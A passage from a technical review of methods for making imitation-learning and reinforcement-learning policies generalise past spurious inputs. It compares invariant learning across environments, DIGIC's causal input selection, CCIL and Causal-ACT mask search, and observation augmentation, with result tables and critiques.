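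### One, two or three environments

Few papers vary the number of training environments while keeping everything else fixed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, did so on six simulated control tasks with camera images. They added either moving backgrounds or changing object colours, trained for 500,000 steps in one, two or three environments, and tested in new ones.

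Their own method, CRESP, learns image features by predicting the distribution of rewards that will follow a fixed sequence of actions. From a given state, those rewards don't depend on the background. CRESP-T is a later version that uses a transformer. The table compares its average returns with those of plain soft actor-critic (SAC) and DrQ, which trains on randomly cropped images.

| Distraction | Method | 1 environment | 2 environments | 3 environments |
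|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds | CRESP-T | 454 | 680 | 672 |
| Backgrounds | DrQ | 499 | 566 | 635 |
| Backgrounds | SAC | 223 | 191 | 195 |
| Colours | CRESP-T | 461 | 560 | 544 |
| Colours | DrQ | 402 | 350 | 378 |
| Colours | SAC | 161 | 122 | 118 |

With moving backgrounds, adding a second training environment raised CRESP-T's return by half, and adding a third had no further effect. DrQ's return also rose steadily there as environments were added, but with changed colours the differences were about the size of the standard errors. SAC gained nothing from extra environments in either case.

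The choice of method also mattered about as much as the number of environments. DrQ with one background did more than twice as well as SAC with three. This does not refute the multi-environment view, because a moving background changes from frame to frame, so even the single training environment contains some of the variation the learner needs. There would be no such variation if one input were always the same multiple of another.

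MISA did poorly in this comparison, with returns of 269 for backgrounds and 147 for colours after training in two environments. But Wang and colleagues state that no method in the comparison used environment labels to learn invariant representations. MISA's classifier needs these labels, so the results are probably not a fair test of the full method.

### When the data mix environments but carry no labels

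Recordings often come from several environments without labels showing which came from where. One option is to infer the grouping with an algorithm, such as environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager and colleagues proposed in 2021. EIIL trains an ordinary model, uses it to divide the data into groups, and then treats the groups as environments for invariant learning.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that this cannot work in general. Their counterexample has a yes-or-no label Y, two yes-or-no features X₁ and X₂, and equal amounts of data from two environments. In the pooled data, both features match the label 63.75% of the time, only X₁ matches 11.25% of the time, only X₂ matches 21.25% of the time, and neither matches 3.75% of the time. Two different processes produce exactly these numbers:

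- X₁ causes the label, which matches it 75% of the time in both environments. X₂ is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- X₂ causes the label, which matches it 85% of the time in both environments. X₁ is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

An algorithm that receives only the pooled data can't distinguish these cases, so any conclusion it draws about which feature is causal is wrong in at least one of them. With environment labels, it can easily identify the causal feature, because that feature's match rate stays constant across environments while the other's changes.

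Lin and colleagues confirmed this with coloured images of handwritten digits. In one dataset the digit's shape determined the label and its colour was spurious, and in the other the roles were reversed. At test time, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape causal | Test accuracy, colour causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
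| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeds when the ordinary model trained in its first stage relies on the spurious feature. In the second dataset, that model relied mostly on the causal feature, and EIIL discarded that feature instead.

The paper's general theorem covers any process whose spurious features are related to the label. The condition appears as P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0, which presumably means a statistical relation. For every such process, another generates the same distribution of inputs and labels but has an invariant feature that was spurious in the first. This is plausible because one can generate any joint distribution by drawing its variables in any order. Without restrictions on the allowed processes, every order is a candidate causal explanation.

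The theorem therefore applies to a learner that knows only the distribution of input–label pairs and makes no further assumptions. Plain behaviour cloning is such a learner if it treats each time step as a separate example. But recorded demonstrations also show what happened after each action. And because the observation comes before the action, an input can't be an effect of the action it accompanies, whereas one feature in each version of the counterexample is an effect of the label. Assumptions such as faithfulness also exclude some of the rival processes. The theorem doesn't establish what a learner could identify using this additional information or such assumptions.

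As an alternative to labels, Lin and colleagues use auxiliary information Z, such as the time or place of a recording. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the data by Z into groups where the spurious relations differ as much as possible, and learns invariant features at the same time. They prove that Z has to satisfy two conditions:

- H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every possible grouping ρ. Once the invariant features X_v are known, the group says nothing more about the label.
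- H(Y | X_s^k) − H(Y | X_s^k, ρ(Z)) ≥ C > 0 for each spurious feature X_s^k and at least one grouping. Some way of dividing the data must change how that feature relates to the label.

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. The first condition excludes groupings that depend on the label and groupings that, like EIIL's, can assign each example freely. In a simulation where a spurious relation changed halfway through the recording period, ZIN received only the time of each example. Its accuracy in the worst of four test environments was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environment labels, 57.3% for ordinary training and 16.8% for EIIL.

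So learning without labels still requires data from different environments. EIIL divides up data merged from several sources, and ZIN needs a grouping in which the spurious relation changes. For a robot whose sensor drifts with wear, the date of each run might provide such a grouping. If all the demonstrations have the same scaling factor, the ratio of copy to original will be the same in every group, however the data are divided, and the second condition fails. Jabri and colleagues' imitation method also needs no domain labels. If such a method learns to ignore a spurious feature, the information has to come from variation within the recordings, from their order in time, or from an assumption about which features are causal.

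### Objections: weak penalties and too few environments

IRM has a poor record outside small problems. Zhang and colleagues and Bica and colleagues report disappointing results, and Lin and colleagues cite findings that it loses much of its effect in large neural networks, as well as research that attributes this mainly to overfitting. Overfitting can have this effect because the IRMv1 penalty is zero whenever a network predicts the expert's action perfectly in every training environment, whichever inputs it uses. The network's error is then zero, so rescaling its predictions can't reduce it. Imitation is especially prone to this problem because many experts always choose the same action in the same state, which makes perfect prediction possible.

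Defenders can reply that this is a fault of one penalty. The classifier in MISA and ICIL makes the same comparison in another way, and it did better in both papers' experiments. IRM also worked on the coloured digits, where the label was partly random, so no network could predict it perfectly from the two features. But a better penalty would not remove the problem entirely, because the shortcut through the environment identifier satisfies both IRM and the classifier.

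A further objection is that two environments may be too few. The number needed depends on how many spurious inputs there are and how they vary. Suppose the inputs include the pole's angle and four copies of it, and every copy has factor 1 in the first training environment and factor 2 in the second. A policy could put a weight of 1 on the original, 5 on one copy and −5 on another. The two copies cancel out in both environments, so the policy is exactly right in training. If those copies have factors 0.5 and −0.5 at test, they no longer cancel, and the policy pushes six times as hard as it should. Ruling out every such combination for a linear policy with m copies of one variable requires at least m + 1 training environments with sufficiently different sets of factors. In practice, training methods that favour small weights will usually avoid the extreme cases.

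The environments also have to differ in a way that reveals what the policy depends on. In Bica and colleagues' test, a CartPole policy that looked only at whether each copy was positive or negative would behave identically at both training factors, so comparing the two environments could not show that it depended on the copies. It would push the cart the wrong way when the test factor was negative. ICIL's good results suggest that it did not learn such a policy, but the two training environments alone don't rule it out.

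Zhang and colleagues respond by citing earlier findings that standard reinforcement learning needs many thousands of environments before it generalises to new ones. They argue that causal assumptions can reduce this number greatly. That may be true, but even a second environment can be hard to get. ICIL needs demonstrations from at least two environments with different interventions on the spurious inputs, and Bica and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used without such data.

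The most direct challenge to this view comes from work on invariant causal prediction itself. Peters and colleagues point out that a single dataset may contain information about causal direction that their method ignores: patterns of conditional independence, non-Gaussian noise, non-linear relations, and noise terms with equal variances. Their method relies solely on differences between environments, so it identifies no causes when it has only one environment. A method that used these other sources of information might identify some.

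## The view that one environment's data can reveal the relevant features

DIGIC relies on conditional independence, one of the sources of information that invariant causal prediction ignores. Chen and colleagues argue that recordings from one environment can be enough to identify the inputs the expert acts on. These inputs are the direct causes of the action, and they leave a distinctive pattern in the data. Each one helps to predict the action even when the learner knows any or all of the other inputs. Once the learner knows all the direct causes, no other input improves the prediction.

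Chen and colleagues also criticise the method of comparing environments. It keeps the features that stay the same across environments, and these aren't necessarily the ones the expert uses.

### A spurious feature that never varies

Their example has three inputs. The action A depends only on X₃. X₁ also depends on X₃ but has no influence on the action. X₂ has one value throughout the first environment and another throughout the second, like an environment identifier. The rest of the distribution is the same in both:

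P(A, X₁, X₃) = P(A | X₃) · P(X₁ | X₃) · P(X₃)

On cart-pole, X₃ could be the direction in which the pole leans, X₁ a warning lamp and X₂ the label. Suppose the pole leans right half the time. The lamp should be on when the pole leans right and off when it leans left, and it is correct 90% of the time. The expert pushes in the direction of the lean 80% of the time, whatever the lamp does. Both environments then produce these figures:

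| Situation | Share of the data | Pushes to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning right, lamp on | 45% | 80% |
| Leaning right, lamp off | 5% | 80% |
| Leaning left, lamp on | 5% | 20% |
| Leaning left, lamp off | 45% | 20% |

Overall, 74% of the pushes go right when the lamp is on and 26% when it is off. Because these percentages are the same in both environments, comparing the environments can rule out the label but not the lamp. The table for either environment alone is enough to rule out the lamp, since for a given lean the chance of a push to the right is the same whether the lamp is on or off.

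The same table suggests a limit to what causal discovery adds. A policy that fits these figures exactly already ignores the lamp, so behaviour cloning with unlimited data would get the right answer without causal analysis. But only one example in ten separates the lamp from the lean, so with limited data a network may keep some weight on the lamp. Removing the lamp from the inputs prevents this.

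### From recordings to a mask

DIGIC identifies the inputs that directly cause the expert's actions, then clones the expert using only those inputs. It doesn't need the whole causal graph. Recorded data usually can't determine the direction of every arrow in that graph, because different graphs can imply the same conditional independences, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

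Chen and colleagues therefore look for something weaker, the moral graph. This is the causal graph with a line added between any two variables that have arrows into the same third variable, and with all arrowheads removed. A variable's neighbours in the moral graph are its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Each observation precedes its action, so the action has no effects among the inputs and its only neighbours are its direct causes. The argument would fail if the inputs included something recorded after the action, such as a brake light that comes on when the driver brakes.

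The next step is to find the neighbours from data, for which DIGIC uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. Suppose the pole's angle has variance 1. A second gauge reports the angle plus independent noise of variance 1, and the expert's push equals the angle plus other independent noise of variance 1. If everything is Gaussian, the entries for each pair are:

| Pair | Covariance | Entry in the inverse |
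|---|---|---|
| Angle and gauge | 1 | −1 |
| Angle and push | 1 | −1 |
| Gauge and push | 1 | 0 |

All three covariances are the same, so they don't show that the expert ignores the gauge. The inverse of the covariance matrix does, because each of its off-diagonal entries is proportional to the correlation that remains between two variables when all the others are held fixed. For Gaussian data, a zero entry means that the graph has no edge between those two variables.

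This rule can fail for other distributions. *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* (Loh and Wainwright, 2013) gives an example with four yes-or-no variables. The inverse has zeros in the right places when the variables form a chain, but it has none when they form a ring, even though two pairs of variables in the ring have no line between them. Adding the product of variables 1 and 3 as a fifth variable produces the correct zero for variables 2 and 4, but not for 1 and 3. Loh and Wainwright prove that adding suitable products always makes the inverse match a version of the graph with some extra lines.

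Choosing those products by hand requires knowing something about the graph. Chen and colleagues instead have a neural network f produce the extra variables, and compute the covariance matrix of

v = [o, a, f(o, a)]

where o is the observation and a is the action. The action's row in the inverse matrix determines a mask, a list with a 1 for every input that DIGIC treats as a direct cause and a 0 for every other input. DIGIC multiplies the observation by this mask and passes the result to an ordinary behaviour cloning network. After training, the mask stays fixed, and the policy no longer needs the discovery step.

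Chen and colleagues train all of this together, including f, to reduce the error in predicting the expert's action. But a mask that keeps a spurious input can make that error just as low, and nothing else in the training objective forces the inverse to match the moral graph. Loh and Wainwright's results therefore motivate this design but don't guarantee that it finds the right inputs.

The main text of the DIGIC paper omits some details needed to reimplement the method. The covariance formula leaves out the division by the number of examples, and the text gives no threshold for treating an entry as zero. An environment identifier that never changes has zero variance, so the code must also handle a covariance matrix with no ordinary inverse.

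### The theorem and its assumptions

Let X be the direct causes of the expert's action in the training environment M₀, and let Y be the outcome of interest, such as the return. The theorem is about the policy

π(A | X) = P_M₀(A | X)

which chooses each action as often as the expert does for the same X. For every environment M in the permitted family, it concludes that

P_M(Y | do(π)) = P_M(Y | do(π_E))

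Here π_E is the expert's policy, and do(·) means running a policy in the environment. The proof idea is that the expert uses the same rule in every permitted environment and the clone has learned that rule for every value of X that can occur, so the two behave identically.

The theorem assumes that data are unlimited and that the learner has already identified the direct causes, X. Its only other assumptions are those about interventions and coverage. Faithfulness is needed earlier, to identify X from recordings.

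Every new environment must result from an intervention on observable variables other than the action and the outcome. This excludes environments where the expert follows a different rule or the task has a new goal. Changing the factor on a scaled copy is allowed. Rescaling the original angle sensor is also allowed, but the conclusion is then less useful because it only guarantees that the policy will do as well as an expert who reads the same inputs. If that expert also relies on the rescaled sensor, both will push too hard.

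**The training data cover the direct causes.** Any value that the direct causes can take in the new environment must also be possible in the training environment. Copies and other spurious inputs can take any values, so Chen and colleagues regard this assumption as much weaker than the usual requirement to cover every input. The assumption excludes a pole that starts at an angle the expert never dealt with, and a change in a cause that was constant in training. For example, if a driver's recordings all come from a city with one speed limit, the data can't show that the driver obeys it. DIGIC would drop that input, and the policy would drive at the wrong speed in a city with a different limit.

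The faithfulness assumption rules out coincidental independences in the data. Chen and colleagues defend it on the grounds that unfaithful models have measure zero: if the strengths of the arrows were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact cancellation would be zero. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) describes this as perhaps the most powerful and frequently used defence. But a learner with finite data can't distinguish a zero correlation from a very small one. The same paper argues that guaranteeing reliable inference requires something close to strong faithfulness, which means that every dependence implied by the graph exceeds some minimum strength. Violations of this condition are not rare, and simulations in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) show that they take up much more of the space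 of possible models as the graph gains loops. The measure-zero defence also fails for exact copies, because the experimenter sets the relation between copy and original deliberately.

DIGIC also needs the learner to observe everything the expert uses. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) studies cases where the learner can't. In one task, the expert steers an ant-like robot through a maze and knows which way the robot faces. The learner has only a compass that the wind can disturb. The compass doesn't influence the expert, but it helps to predict the expert's turns because it contains information about the robot's hidden orientation. A search for conditional independences among the learner's inputs would therefore wrongly keep it. Tagor and colleagues instead choose the inputs using a causal graph that they supply in advance. The tests with scaled copies don't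 have this problem, since the learner receives all the variables that the expert acts on.

### DIGIC's results

In the single-domain experiment on six Gym tasks, Chen and colleagues compared DIGIC with plain behaviour cloning and with CCIL. CCIL trains one policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then chooses a subset by trying the policy out or by asking the expert.

DIGIC generally had a higher average total reward than behaviour cloning and CCIL in the shifted environments. It mostly matched the expert in the original environments, so dropping inputs seems to have done little harm there. CCIL generalised better than behaviour cloning but failed on some tasks. The main text plots total reward over training but gives no table of values, so DIGIC's advantage is hard to quantify.

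The source of the advantage is also unclear. DIGIC removed the environment identifier in all six tasks but left most or all of the copies in place in four of them, so removing copies can explain little of any improvement on those four.

They tested the three-variable example on two control tasks, using a spurious feature that stays the same in every training environment. IRM generalised about as well as behaviour cloning. IRM-DIGIC, which combines IRM with DIGIC's selection of inputs, had the best results.

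This fits their argument that the two kinds of evidence complement each other, because differences between environments expose some spurious features and conditional independence exposes others. But IRM may have done poorly for reasons other than the constant feature, since adding an IRM penalty to behaviour cloning generally brought no improvement in Bica and colleagues' experiments even without such a feature. Running the same methods with the extra feature removed would help to settle this.

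### Causal confusion

CCIL comes from earlier work on a different kind of failure. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road, the network fails to brake because the light stays off until the network brakes. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives well. De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification, or causal confusion. Its typical symptom is that a policy does worse when it receives more information.

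They reproduced the problem by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs of five tasks: Mountain Car, Hopper and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. All the cloned policies had almost no error on held-out recordings, but those given the previous action needed far more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. On Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

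De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in a realistic driving game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it travelled only about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

They attribute these failures to a correlation that changes within the same environment. During recording, the expert's behaviour creates the correlation between the light and the braking. When the learned policy takes over, its own actions determine the light, so the correlation changes.

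They also tested whether recordings alone could identify the causes, using Mountain Car with the previous action added. For each input, they measured how much information it gave about the expert's action, first by itself and then given the previous state and action:

| Input | Information about the action | The same, given the previous state and action |
|---|---|---|
| State variable 1 (cause) | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
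| State variable 2 (cause) | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action (spurious) | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

In the last column, almost nothing is left for any input, so the test would indicate that the expert acts on none of them. This happens because Mountain Car is deterministic. The previous state and action determine the current state exactly, so it adds nothing once they are known. Faithfulness fails, and de Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the causes requires interventions.

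Their result is a problem for DIGIC's general approach but does not directly refute it. DIGIC conditions each input on the other current inputs, not on the past. In this task, once the position and velocity are known, the previous action adds no information about what a deterministic expert will do, whereas the velocity still matters when the position and previous action are known. A test on recorded data could therefore separate the causes from the previous action, provided it conditions on the right variables, in this case the current inputs.

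### Trying out subsets of the inputs

The name CCIL comes from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), whose own method needs no access to the environment because it assumes from the start that the previous action is the spurious input. CCIL makes no such assumption. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible masks, and de Haan and colleagues train one network to work with all of them by minimising

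E_G [ ℓ( f([X ⊙ G, G]), A ) ]

G is a random mask of zeros and ones, X ⊙ G is the observation with the masked inputs set to zero, and ℓ is the error in predicting the expert's action A. The network also receives the mask, so it can distinguish an input that was already zero from one that the mask removed. For images, another network first compresses each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, and the masks apply to those.

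They then search for the best mask in one of two ways:

- In policy execution, the network runs for one episode with a sampled mask, and the episode's return is the mask's score.
- In expert queries, a mixture of the masked policies runs first and visits a range of states. The expert then gives the right action in those states where the masks disagree most, and each mask's score depends on how well it predicts these answers.

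Trying every mask would take too long, so a linear regression estimates how much each input adds to the score. The search samples masks with high estimated scores more often and ends with the highest-scoring one.

With policy execution, CCIL needed tens of episodes on Mountain Car and Hopper to nearly match a policy without the spurious input. De Haan and colleagues confirmed that it had chosen the right inputs. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. On Pong and UpNDown, CCIL matched a policy trained on compressed images without the previous action. Expert queries also helped on Mountain Car and Hopper but not on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for a high score.

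The method needs inputs that are worth removing separately. No mask can remove the previous action if it is part of every input. When de Haan and colleagues rotated Mountain Car's three inputs so that each one mixed the position, velocity and previous action, the return fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

### What an intervention adds to recorded data

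Running a policy provides information that recordings lack. If the policy relies on the previous action, it may repeat its own mistakes, and the low return reveals this. The trial can be run in the training environment because the policy's own behaviour breaks the correlation between the previous action and the correct next one.

Scaled copies are different because the copy remains the same multiple of the original whatever the policy does in the training environment. A mask that keeps the copy and drops the original can therefore earn the same return as one that does the reverse, and asking the expert for more actions in that environment doesn't help distinguish them. A trial with a different scaling factor would, but it would amount to using a second environment, even if the experimenter collected no demonstrations there.

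Chen and colleagues note that CCIL, unlike DIGIC, needs interventional data, but the main text of *DIGIC* doesn't specify where they ran the trials that selected CCIL's masks. The location affects how to interpret the comparison between the two methods. If they used the training environment, CCIL had no way to choose correctly between a copy and its original. If they used the shifted environment, CCIL had an advantage over DIGIC and still did worse.

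Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, propose a milder intervention, choosing the state in which a run begins. Their algorithm needs no expert queries, rewards or known causal graph. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it keeps every input that influences the expert, and that choosing initial states reduces the number of other inputs it keeps. They apply it to CartPole and Reacher, a simulated arm. This intervention can break correlations that the expert's past behaviour created, but it doesn't change a copy's factor, since the copy follows whatever state the experimenter chooses.

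### Causal-ACT: a robot with distractor cubes

A more recent method uses the same search on a harder task. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-arm robot called ALOHA to pick up a red cube with its right arm and pass it to its left. The policy received images from a camera above the table, along with the positions of the arms' joints. During training, six other cubes lay on the table, and their places and colours never changed. The researchers removed these six cubes at test time.

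Causal-ACT builds on the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts the next 100 actions at once. Causal-ACT adds random masks to the image features during training and then searches for the best mask by running the policy, as CCIL does.

They compared it with domain randomisation, in which the demonstrations contain different numbers of distractor cubes in varying colours and positions. The number of cubes, i, ranged from one to six with probability proportional to iᵏ, so all six numbers are equally likely at k = 0, and six cubes become more common as k grows. The success rates below are for tests without distractors, averaged over three trained policies with 50 episodes each.

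| Policy | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Passed it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| ACT, randomised, always six distractors | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| ACT, randomised, k = 6 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| ACT, randomised, k = 3 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| ACT, randomised, k = 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Causal-ACT | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
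| Causal-ACT with no features masked | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

With the distractors still present, ACT passed the cube over in 89% of episodes and Causal-ACT in 96%. (The paper's text gives Causal-ACT's rate without distractors as 0.88, but that is the rate for touching the cube. Both of its results tables have 0.82 for passing it over.)

After the change, Causal-ACT did much better than ACT and better than most versions of domain randomisation. The version of domain randomisation with equal probabilities did better than Causal-ACT, but it needed new demonstrations with varied distractors. Causal-ACT used the original demonstrations, though it also needed trial runs with a reward, which domain randomisation doesn't require.

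The search probably did not find the causal features. The image encoder produces 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 features, and the search used 50 iterations with one scored episode in each. A linear regression can't determine 153,600 contributions from 50 scores. A random mask already raised the success rate from 0.23 to 0.48, so a good part of the improvement comes from training with random masks, whichever features they remove. Random masks remove about half the features, so the network never trained with all of them. This would explain the very low score with no features masked, as the researchers also suggest.

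Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's action can be a well-defined function of its causes even when the features aren't independent of one another. But this doesn't solve the problem in de Haan and colleagues' rotation experiment. If one image feature responds to both the red cube and a distractor, a mask can't remove the distractor without also removing the cube.

Whether Causal-ACT counts as single-domain generalisation depends on where the trial runs took place. The published algorithm scores each mask by the reward from running the policy, but doesn't specify whether the distractors were on the table. If they were, the result is a case of generalising from one environment, although a mask that keeps the distractors could also score well there, as ACT's 89% shows. If they weren't, the search chose the mask using up to 50 episodes in the test environment. The improvement from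 0.48 to 0.82 would then be easier to explain, but the evaluation would no longer be zero-shot.

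## The view that variation must be added from outside: augmentation and pretraining

In the robot experiment with distractor cubes, the best results came from new demonstrations with randomly varied cubes rather than from searching the original recordings for causal features. The view behind this approach is that the designer should supply any variation the data lack. An engineer who builds a cart-pole controller knows without consulting the data that the colour of the wall is irrelevant, even if the wall was grey in every recording.

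Collecting new demonstrations takes a lot of work, and it amounts to training in several environments. Data augmentation takes less work, because the designer only writes a function t that alters an observation in a harmless way, such as recolouring the wall. For every recorded observation x and action a, the learner then also trains on the pair (t(x), a).

### How one environment becomes many

If t stays the same throughout a run, the policy receives

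x = t(q_e(s, η))

which is just another observation function. The state, the dynamics and the reward haven't changed. Each choice of t therefore creates a new member of the block-MDP family, and a program can draw a new t at random for every run or even every image. The same trick works in reinforcement learning, where the learner alters the stored observations and keeps the actions and rewards.

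For this to be safe, the right action for the altered observation has to be the same as for the original:

π*(t(x)) = π*(x)

Recolouring the wall satisfies this condition, but mirroring the image doesn't, because a pole leaning left would appear to lean right and the correct push would reverse. Other mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose a robot has to pick up a red cube and leave blue ones alone. Random recolouring destroys the information it needs, but if every recording contains only a red cube and no blue ones, the error can't be detected from the data.

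The artificial changes also have to prepare the policy for the changes it will meet in deployment. Varying only the wall's colour, for example, doesn't prepare it for a camera that moves. The designer has to guess which changes to include, and more data from the training environment can't confirm that guess. DIGIC's faithfulness assumption, by contrast, concerns the statistics of the recordings and takes the same form for every task.

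### Scaling and noise for numerical observations

For observations that are lists of numbers, two simple alterations are

x′ = z·x, with z drawn from U(α, β)

x′ = x + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

The first is random amplitude scaling, one of the augmentations in RAD, which Laskin and colleagues published in 2020. It multiplies the whole observation by one random number, which trains the policy to tolerate sensor rescaling.

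The tolerance a policy can achieve depends on its actions. Suppose a cart-pole policy can only push left or right, and pushes right whenever a weighted sum of the four readings is positive. Multiplying all the readings by the same positive number never changes the sign of that sum, so the policy's action stays the same. Training with amplitude scaling moves a neural network towards rules of this kind.

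A policy that chooses the strength of its push is worse off, because a single reading doesn't reveal the factor. Suppose the right push equals the true angular velocity s, and the policy multiplies its reading z·s by a weight w. With z drawn from U(0.5, 1.5), the least-squares weight is

w = E[z] / E[z²] = 1 / (1 + 1/12) ≈ 0.92

If the sensor's readings later double, the policy pushes 1.85 times as hard as it should, rather than twice as hard without augmentation. A wider range, U(0, 2), gives w = 0.75. The policy then pushes 1.5 times as hard as it should after doubling, but too weakly when the sensor is normal.

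Scaled copies are a different problem, and the choice of which inputs to scale matters. The table assumes a linear policy that receives s and one copy of it, scaled by a factor of 1 in training. All random factors come from U(0.5, 1.5), and the last two columns give the push as a multiple of the correct push.

| Inputs scaled in training | Weight on original | Weight on copy | Push at test factor 3 | Push at test factor −0.5 |
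|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, by the same random factor | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.85 | 0.23 |
| Both, by separate random factors | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.92 | 0.24 |
| Only the copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, any two weights that add up to 0.92 fit the training data equally well, and the even split is one example. A common factor leaves the ratio of copy to original unchanged, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Separate factors make matters slightly worse because they make both inputs unreliable, and the best policy then averages them.

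Scaling only the copy solves the problem completely, but the designer has to know which input is the copy, and a designer who knows that could delete it instead.

Added noise can even favour the copy. Suppose the copy's training factor is 2, and the designer adds independent noise to each input, with one tenth the variance of s. The copy is the clearer signal because its values are twice as large. The least-squares policy gets four fifths of its push from the copy, and at a test factor of −0.5 the two inputs' contributions cancel and the policy doesn't push.

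### When noise in training helps

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of training noise on simulated robots. Their most detailed results are for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, with policies trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared ordinary training with training under four kinds of disturbance:

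- Observation noise, added to the readings at every step.
- Action noise, added to the motor commands at every step.
- Environment noise, which changes physical quantities such as the wind at every step.
- Changed dynamics, where mass, friction, gravity and wind take new values for each run and then stay fixed.

They trained 12 policies per setting with disturbances of scale 0.2 and tested each policy in 20 runs at scales 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The table gives average test returns, first for ordinary training and then for training with the matching disturbance.

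| Disturbance at test | Scale 0 | Scale 0.2 | Scale 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 3,724 / 3,683 | 2,522 / 3,036 | 938 / 1,304 |
| Action noise | 3,679 / 3,597 | 2,096 / 3,044 | 920 / 1,952 |
| Environment noise | 3,756 / 3,762 | 3,134 / 3,225 | 2,529 / 2,660 |
| Changed dynamics | 3,725 / 3,418 | 3,229 / 2,985 | 2,462 / 2,468 |

Training with noise clearly helped against observation and action noise, including noise at twice the training level. It had no clear benefit against environment noise or changed dynamics. Across all five tasks in the study, noisy training generally helped, and some of the benefit carried over from one kind of disturbance to another. But on some tasks it made learning more likely to fail, especially when the noise was in the observations.

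These results provide little evidence about rescaled sensors. Observation noise differs at every step and averages out over time, whereas a wrong scale pushes every action in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues kept the sensors' systematic behaviour the same in training and test.

They also found that, across seven variants of PPO, a higher training return usually went with lower robustness at test. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah with observation noise, the correlation was −0.95, though it was close to zero for a double pendulum. A developer who chooses an augmentation by its training return may therefore discard the one that generalises best.

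### Weak and strong augmentation for images

Images allow many more alterations. Weak augmentations leave the picture almost intact. The usual one is the random shift, which pads the image by a few pixels and crops it back to its original size at a random offset. DrQ and its successor DrQ-v2 rely on it, mainly to learn faster. Strong augmentations change the picture substantially. Common ones include:

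- Random overlay, which blends each frame with an unrelated photograph.
- Random convolution, which passes the frame through a filter with random weights and so changes its colours and textures.
- Spectrum random masking (SRM), which removes some of the image's spatial frequencies.

Strong augmentation can disrupt reinforcement learning because the learner uses its own estimates of future return as training targets, and distorted images can make those estimates erratic. SVEA (2021) reduces this problem by training the value estimates on a weighted mixture of clean and augmented data.

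SODA, a method from about the same time, uses a consistency loss. The learner encodes a clean image and an augmented version of it, and the loss penalises the distance between the two codes. This guides the encoder more directly than a reward does, because the loss compares two images known to show the same state. An encoder that gave every image the same code would also have zero consistency loss, so the method needs another loss that requires useful codes, such as the one for estimating returns.

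### VIGOR: consistency in a model that predicts ahead

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to model-based reinforcement learning. It builds on TD-MPC2, which learns an encoder and a dynamics model that predicts the next code from the current code and an action. At each step, TD-MPC2 uses the model to compare many action sequences, each three steps long in *VIGOR*, and carries out the first action of the best one.

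A changed background can distort such a system's code of the current image. The dynamics model then bases its predictions on the distorted code, so the error can grow over the planned steps. VIGOR has one component for the training images, one for the error in the code and one for the error in the predictions.

Asymmetric augmentation randomly splits each training batch into two halves. It applies only a random shift of up to 4 pixels to one half. It applies a shift to the other half, then averages each frame pixel by pixel with a photograph from Places, a large collection of scenes.

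**Dynamics-level consistency.** Starting from the codes of this mixed batch, the dynamics model predicts several steps ahead. The loss compares each prediction with the code of the frame that really came next, with only weak augmentation. For one step it is

L_DC = ‖d(z_t, a_t) − sg(z^w_{t+1})‖²

Here d is the dynamics model, z_t is a code from the mixed batch, and z^w_{t+1} is the weakly augmented target. The stop-gradient sg means training adjusts the prediction towards the target, not the reverse. A rollout that starts from a heavily altered image is therefore trained to produce the same codes as one that starts from a nearly clean image.

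**Encoder-level stabilisation.** This is a consistency loss adapted from SODA. It compares the strongly and weakly augmented codes of the same frame after rescaling both to length 1:

L_ES = ‖ z^ws/‖z^ws‖ − sg(z^w)/‖z^w‖ ‖²

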